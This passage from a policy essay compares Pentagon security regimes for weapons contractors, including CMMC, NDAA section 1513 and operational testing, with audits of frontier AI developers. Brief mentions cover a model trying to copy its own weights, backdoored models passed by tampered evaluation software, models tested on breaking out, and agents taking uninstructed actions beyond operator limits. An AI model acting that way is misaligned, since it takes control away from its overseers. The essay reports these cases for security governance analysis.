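| 3 | The same kind of information, in the highest-priority programmes | The 110, plus 24 designed for skilled state attackers | A government assessment centre, every three years |

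A senior official at the company must also affirm every year that it still complies. At Level 2, the company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it doesn't meet, so the worst possible score is −203. A company with at least 88 points and only minor gaps can get a conditional certificate, and then has 180 days to fix those gaps.

The same duties pass down to subcontractors. In 2017 Australian officials disclosed that a hacker had taken about 30 gigabytes of defence data, some of it on the F-35 fighter, from a subcontractor with about 50 employees. The 30-person firm that licenses the example developer's weights is in a similar position, but no contract rule imposes such duties on it.

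The rule that put CMMC into contracts took effect on 10 November 2025, starting with self-assessments. It scheduled general use of outside assessors for November 2026, Level 3 for November 2027, and full coverage for November 2028.

### Authorisation, testing and inspectors in the plant

Before the missile's computers go into service, a named official has to grant an authorisation to operate. She reviews the security controls, which come mostly from NIST's catalogue, along with the test results and the known but unfixed weaknesses. If she signs, she accepts the remaining risk on the department's behalf. An authorisation has traditionally lasted up to three years. In September 2025 the department announced a new system, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which relies more on automation and continuous monitoring.

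Operational testers then examine the missile in two stages. In the first, they work openly with the programme's engineers to find as many vulnerabilities as they can. In the second, they imitate an enemy and attack the system while a military crew operates it, to see whether the crew can still hit the target. This shows the effect of an attack better than a count of vulnerabilities does. A frontier developer could similarly check whether it can finish a training run correctly while testers attack the cluster.

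The results of these tests suggest that plans and authorisations do not reliably make a system secure. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that from 2012 to 2017 testers found mission-critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapons under development that they examined. In one case, two testers got into a system in an hour and had full control within a day. Another programme had fixed only one of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment. The department has since tightened its rules, but in May 2025 it also cut about half the staff of the office that oversees operational testing.

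During production, the Defense Contract Management Agency keeps staff inside major contractors' plants. They check that the work meets the contract, and can refuse to accept a missile that doesn't. Their main concerns are quality, cost and schedule. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, a separate body, oversees how contractors protect classified information. Anyone who wants "Pentagon-style inspectors" at AI companies therefore has to decide which of these two jobs the inspectors would do.

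### Section 1513: the same machinery for AI

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual U.S. defence authorisation act, requires the secretary of defense to extend these methods to AI. He must write a framework for the physical security and cybersecurity of AI systems that the department acquires, then require contractors that develop, deploy, store or host those systems to follow it. This would be much stronger than section 6601 of the same act, which only asks the NSA for guidance.

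The section's list of components is unusually complete, covering source code, model weights, details of the methods and algorithms, the data used in development, and the software that evaluates whether a system is trustworthy. Evaluation software is easy to overlook, but an intruder who alters the example developer's could make a backdoored model look safe without changing the model.

The framework must cover insider threats, poisoned data, tampering, theft, continuous monitoring and incident reporting, and should build on CMMC where feasible. It must prioritise the most capable AI systems, and its strictest requirements must give them protection similar to that given to national security systems, the federal systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified information. Developers still at or just below RAND's SL3 would need to do a lot of work to meet these requirements.

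Congress also required the secretary to weigh the drawbacks of slower AI development and deployment against the benefits of better security. That gives contractors a legal basis for arguing against the most disruptive controls. The provision doesn't specify how much weight to give each side, so one secretary could require a control such as isolating research networks and the next could drop it.

The framework's biggest limit is that it covers only AI that the department acquires. If the example developer sells the department its current model, the section also covers the code and data behind that model, but not the successor already in training, which a spy would probably prefer to steal.

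Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that the section sets no deadline for the framework or the contract requirements. The section required only a status update to Congress by 16 June 2026. A companion provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the department until the same date to adopt a security policy for its own use of AI. The provision also ordered a review of current practice, including staff use of unauthorised AI tools and foreign models, and a report on it by 31 August. The update and the report go to congressional committees, and neither section requires the department to publish them. Contractors may therefore first see the requirements when the department proposes a change to its contracting rules.

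### Bills on contractors' incidents, and the 2027 act

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would apply to companies that develop or provide a frontier model to the department under a contract. The secretary would decide which models count as frontier. The bill's definition of a "covered incident" includes:

- theft of weights, or a model's own attempt to copy them
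- credible evidence of an attempted theft, or of a serious vulnerability to one
- attempts by a foreign adversary to get at sensitive information through insiders or deception
- poisoned or altered training data, checkpoints, safety filters or evaluation systems
- worrying model behaviour that the department didn't know about, such as a marked increase in hacking ability or progress towards automating AI research.

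Theft would count even if nobody got hurt, unlike under California's law. The wording on theft also refers to "an artificial intelligence model" rather than the model the department bought, so the loss of a contractor's internal research model could qualify. The supply-chain wording covers only compromises that could affect the model or system provided to the department. Large companies find serious vulnerabilities all the time, so the breadth of the wording could leave the department with far more notices than its staff can read.

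The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee in June. In October, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) described another proposal, which would have the secretary create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

The 2027 defence act is the most obvious place to give section 1513 a deadline or extend it to models the department hasn't bought. In November, though, members of both parties were pressing to use the year-end defence bill to tighten export controls on AI chips, according to Lau and colleagues. Export controls affect who can buy the chips and wouldn't make either change to section 1513.

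### Where the two kinds of examination differ

| Point | Weapons programme | Audit of a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | The contract, backed by procurement law | Usually the developer's consent |
| What the examiner looks at | A product built to the department's requirements | Research that continues after every release |
| Timing | Before each stage, and before delivery | Often yearly, with extra reviews after major changes |
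| Who bears the loss | Mostly the government, which also pays for much of the protection | The developer, its customers and the public |
| Vetting | Government investigations; clearances almost only for US citizens | Private background checks; many important staff are foreign |
| Secrecy | Public standards, secret plans and test results | Confidential findings with a public summary |
| Pace | Almost 12 years from programme start to first capability | A major model about every 110 days |
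| Cost of refusing | Loss of the contract, perhaps of later ones too | Often nothing formal |

A defence department has good reason to pay to protect a missile's design, because a theft would reduce the value of a weapon it has paid for. A frontier developer also loses from a theft, but much of the harm may fall on people who have no say in its budget. In a hypothetical case, a security control costs $50 million and lowers the chance of theft by five percentage points. A theft would cost the company $500 million and everyone else $5 billion. The company won't buy the control, because it would reduce the company's own expected losses by only $25 million, even though it would reduce total expected losses by $275 million. A company can therefore make a sensible business decision and still have too little security to protect everyone else.

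**Object and timing.** The programme office knows roughly what a missile will do before anyone builds it, so it can choose the protection in advance. An AI developer may discover a dangerous ability only when it tests a checkpoint. The closest equivalent to the Pentagon's stages is the process in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it is released to outside customers. OpenAI also trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. These checks are sensible and well timed, but OpenAI itself decides whether a model has passed, whereas a missile manufacturer can't approve its own missile.

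AI agents also differ from missiles because they can attack the company that makes them. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued in October put such behaviour in a separate category called a "control incident". Unlike an ordinary cyber incident, in which someone attacks the system, a control incident is one in which the AI system itself takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. If a hacker tricks an agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so the event falls outside the new category. A program protection plan written for a missile would cover the hacker but probably not an agent that acts without instructions.

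**Vetting and foreign staff.** The government can search criminal, financial and intelligence records before it clears an engineer, and cleared staff must report certain foreign contacts. The government also checks whether a foreign owner could control the company. A private AI developer can do only a small part of this, and defence rules would exclude many of the people it depends on. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Some have since become citizens, but a citizens-only rule would still exclude a large share of the staff. It seems better to require government vetting for the few people who can copy weights or change access rules, and to let others work through restricted software.

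**Secrecy.** The Pentagon keeps a missile's protection plan secret, but anyone can download SP 800-171, which sets out what a contractor has to do. The federal review of frontier models is more secretive. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* observes that nobody would trust medicines approved by secret methods, but it also defends some secrecy because early knowledge of a model's hacking abilities could be strategically valuable. Both points are reasonable, and the defence approach can satisfy both by publishing the requirements while keeping the test results and vulnerabilities secret.

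Major defence programmes move much more slowly than frontier AI development. GAO reported in 2025 that they were expected to take almost 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, though software projects can be much faster. About 40 major AI models could appear in that time. A three-year certificate suits a machine shop whose network hardly changes, but three years is too long for a frontier developer.

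A missile manufacturer with one main customer can't easily refuse that customer's security terms. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to bring commercial AI quickly into military and intelligence work. That is enough to rent the example developer's cluster for about seven months. An AI company with large commercial revenue could turn down its share of that money if the security terms would slow all its research.

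The government can also apply informal pressure. De Mooy thinks developers probably go along with the voluntary federal review because resisting would be worse for them. Such pressure may get quick results, but it's hard for a developer to plan a secure building without knowing what the government will demand.

The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in November, would make refusal much harder. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model. This process resembles an authorisation to operate, but like the voluntary review, it would come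 too late to protect the weights during development.

### The example developer, with and without a defence contract

Suppose the example developer licenses its released model to the Pentagon, which runs a copy in an approved government cloud. The developer's staff keep the contract's sensitive documents on a small, separate office network. The table shows which systems someone outside the company would examine in each case. The last column assumes the developer also pays for the broad voluntary audit described earlier.

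| System | No defence contract | Contract, CMMC only | Contract, section 1513 in force | Voluntary frontier audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's copy in the government cloud | Doesn't exist | Yes, through the authorisation to operate | Yes | Probably not, without clearances |
| Office network with contract documents | Doesn't exist | Yes | Yes | Briefly |
| Developer's own copies of the same weights | No | No | Yes | Yes |
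| Code, training data and evaluation software for that model | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Login and device-management systems | No | Only if they serve the office network | Probably | Yes |
| Next model's checkpoints | No | No | Only where it shares systems with the licensed model | Yes |
| Internal-only models and agent sandboxes | No | No | Probably not | Yes |

As the second column shows, defence standards do not necessarily cover a contractor's whole business. CMMC protects the government's information, and a developer's weights would usually not count because the developer created them with its own money for commercial sale. The developer could hold a valid Level 2 certificate for its office network while 1,000 people had access to its checkpoint store. Contractors often set up small separate networks like this to keep the assessment cheap, which is legitimate.

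CMMC doesn't apply to contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial products, and an unmodified model might qualify as one. The contracting rules behind CMMC also don't automatically cover "other transaction" agreements, the flexible kind that the Pentagon used for a prototype deal with OpenAI in 2025. Section 1513 should close this second gap, because it refers to a "contract or other agreement".

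Without section 1513, the contract also gives strong protection only to the Pentagon's copy of the model. A thief would instead target the same two terabytes of weights on the developer's commercial servers. A defence contract protects a model from theft only if its terms also cover every other copy of the weights.

Even with the section in force, the most valuable targets could go unexamined. The developer could train its next model on a new cluster with separate accounts and truthfully tell the Pentagon that the cluster has no connection to anything the Pentagon has bought. If the Pentagon licensed that model a year later, the model would have gone a year without protection, and someone might already have stolen it. The contract could fix this by covering, from the start of training, any model the developer expects to offer as a replacement. Some developers would refuse, and the Pentagon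 would then have to decide whether it wanted the model enough to drop the requirement.

Frontier audits also have gaps. A private auditor can't read intelligence reports about a chip supplier, and may not be allowed into the room with the Pentagon's copy. If the developer has no defence contract and buys no audit, no outsider examines any of the systems in the table unless a state or European law covers them.

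### What to borrow, and what CMMC's record suggests

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, published in November 2026, argues that the government should treat AI as it treats nuclear material, dangerous pathogens and weapons. It objects to companies deciding for themselves, as they do now, which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It proposes that federal agencies write a public scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards at each level. Federal examiners would work inside the leading developers, with full access to facilities and models, and their checks would include whether the safeguards would prevent theft. For high-risk military and intelligence uses, AI would need independent testing before deployment, and contractors would have to disclose known risks and significant incidents.

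The paper also recommends holding companies liable if they knowingly hide serious risks or recklessly ignore warning signs. American courts can protect a military contractor from lawsuits over a design that the government approved, if the product matched the specification and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. The paper warns that this protection could cover AI companies even for risks they should have foreseen. Government engineers can examine a missile's design before approving it, but nobody can yet predict everything a model will do from its weights, so government approval is a weaker reason to excuse an AI developer.

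*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) similarly argues that Washington should treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. The difference between private and public losses is a good reason to agree. Some developers accept part of the argument. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says governments should require model developers, the services that host models, and the businesses that use them to secure the systems they control.

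The nuclear comparison is weaker. Officials can place a nuclear facility in a hazard category largely by measuring how much radioactive material it holds. A model's test results vary with the tools and instructions it gets, and someone may discover a new ability months after release. The agencies could still write a useful scale, but they would have to expect borderline cases and revise the levels often.

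CMMC's cost is a poor argument against auditing frontier developers. The Pentagon estimated that about 76,600 companies would need an outside Level 2 assessment, at roughly $105,000 for a small company over three years, not counting the security measures themselves. That is about 25,500 assessments a year, which would take more than 1,000 teams if each could do 25. The price is serious for a machine shop with 20 employees, and some such shops may stop doing defence work. But there are very few frontier developers, and $105,000 pays for less than three hours of the example developer's cluster. The controls would be the expensive part for a developer, especially any that slow its research.

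Delay is a better objection. CMMC began with a provision in the 2020 defence act and, as Crowell & Moring notes, took years to finalise. Nearly six years passed before the requirement entered contracts, and many contractors were still unprepared when it arrived. At the current rate, developers would release about 20 major models in that time. The November paper's six-month target for a whole hazard scale looks optimistic by comparison. Congress could reduce the delay by first making a short list of existing measures binding, such as a limit on who can copy weights, and adding the harder ones later.

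Security requirements can also delay companies, which is why section 1513 mentions the downside of slower development. But some delay is tolerable. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the company had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). If the example developer left its whole cluster idle for six weeks, it would waste about $40 million in rent. It could reduce that waste by using the chips for other work, but it would also lose time against its competitors. A binding rule would reduce this disadvantage by delaying domestic competitors too, though not foreign ones.

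The evidence that companies can comply only on paper is particularly strong. In January 2021 the American contractor MORSECORP reported a security score of 104 out of 110. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired calculated the score as −142. The company didn't correct its official score until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case. MORSECORP had assessed itself, so the case supports CMMC's move to outside assessors. But the weapons tests GAO reviewed suggest that outside assessors would still miss some weaknesses.

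The government could act in this case because the company had made false statements to get public money, and the law rewards whistleblowers who report such fraud. A developer with no federal contract doesn't face that risk. A rule for frontier AI would need its own penalty for false security claims and protection for employees who expose them.

Government inspectors would solve one problem that private auditors have. A staff member at the evaluation organisation METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep good relations with developers so that they can keep working with them (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). A panel advising the state's governor suggested that officials consider assigning auditors to companies. Amodei's November outline would give embedded evaluators "employee-like access"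 and let the government block models that fail independent safety tests. The voluntary White House accord, by contrast, lets each company choose its own auditor.

On-site inspectors help only if someone acts on what they find. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in 2023. An inspector at a frontier developer needs something like the plant inspector's power to reject a missile. For security, the most useful version would be the power to keep real weights out of a cluster until the company has fixed a critical vulnerability. Each decision would need a deadline and a quick appeal, because a mistaken order could cost the example developer almost $1 million a day.
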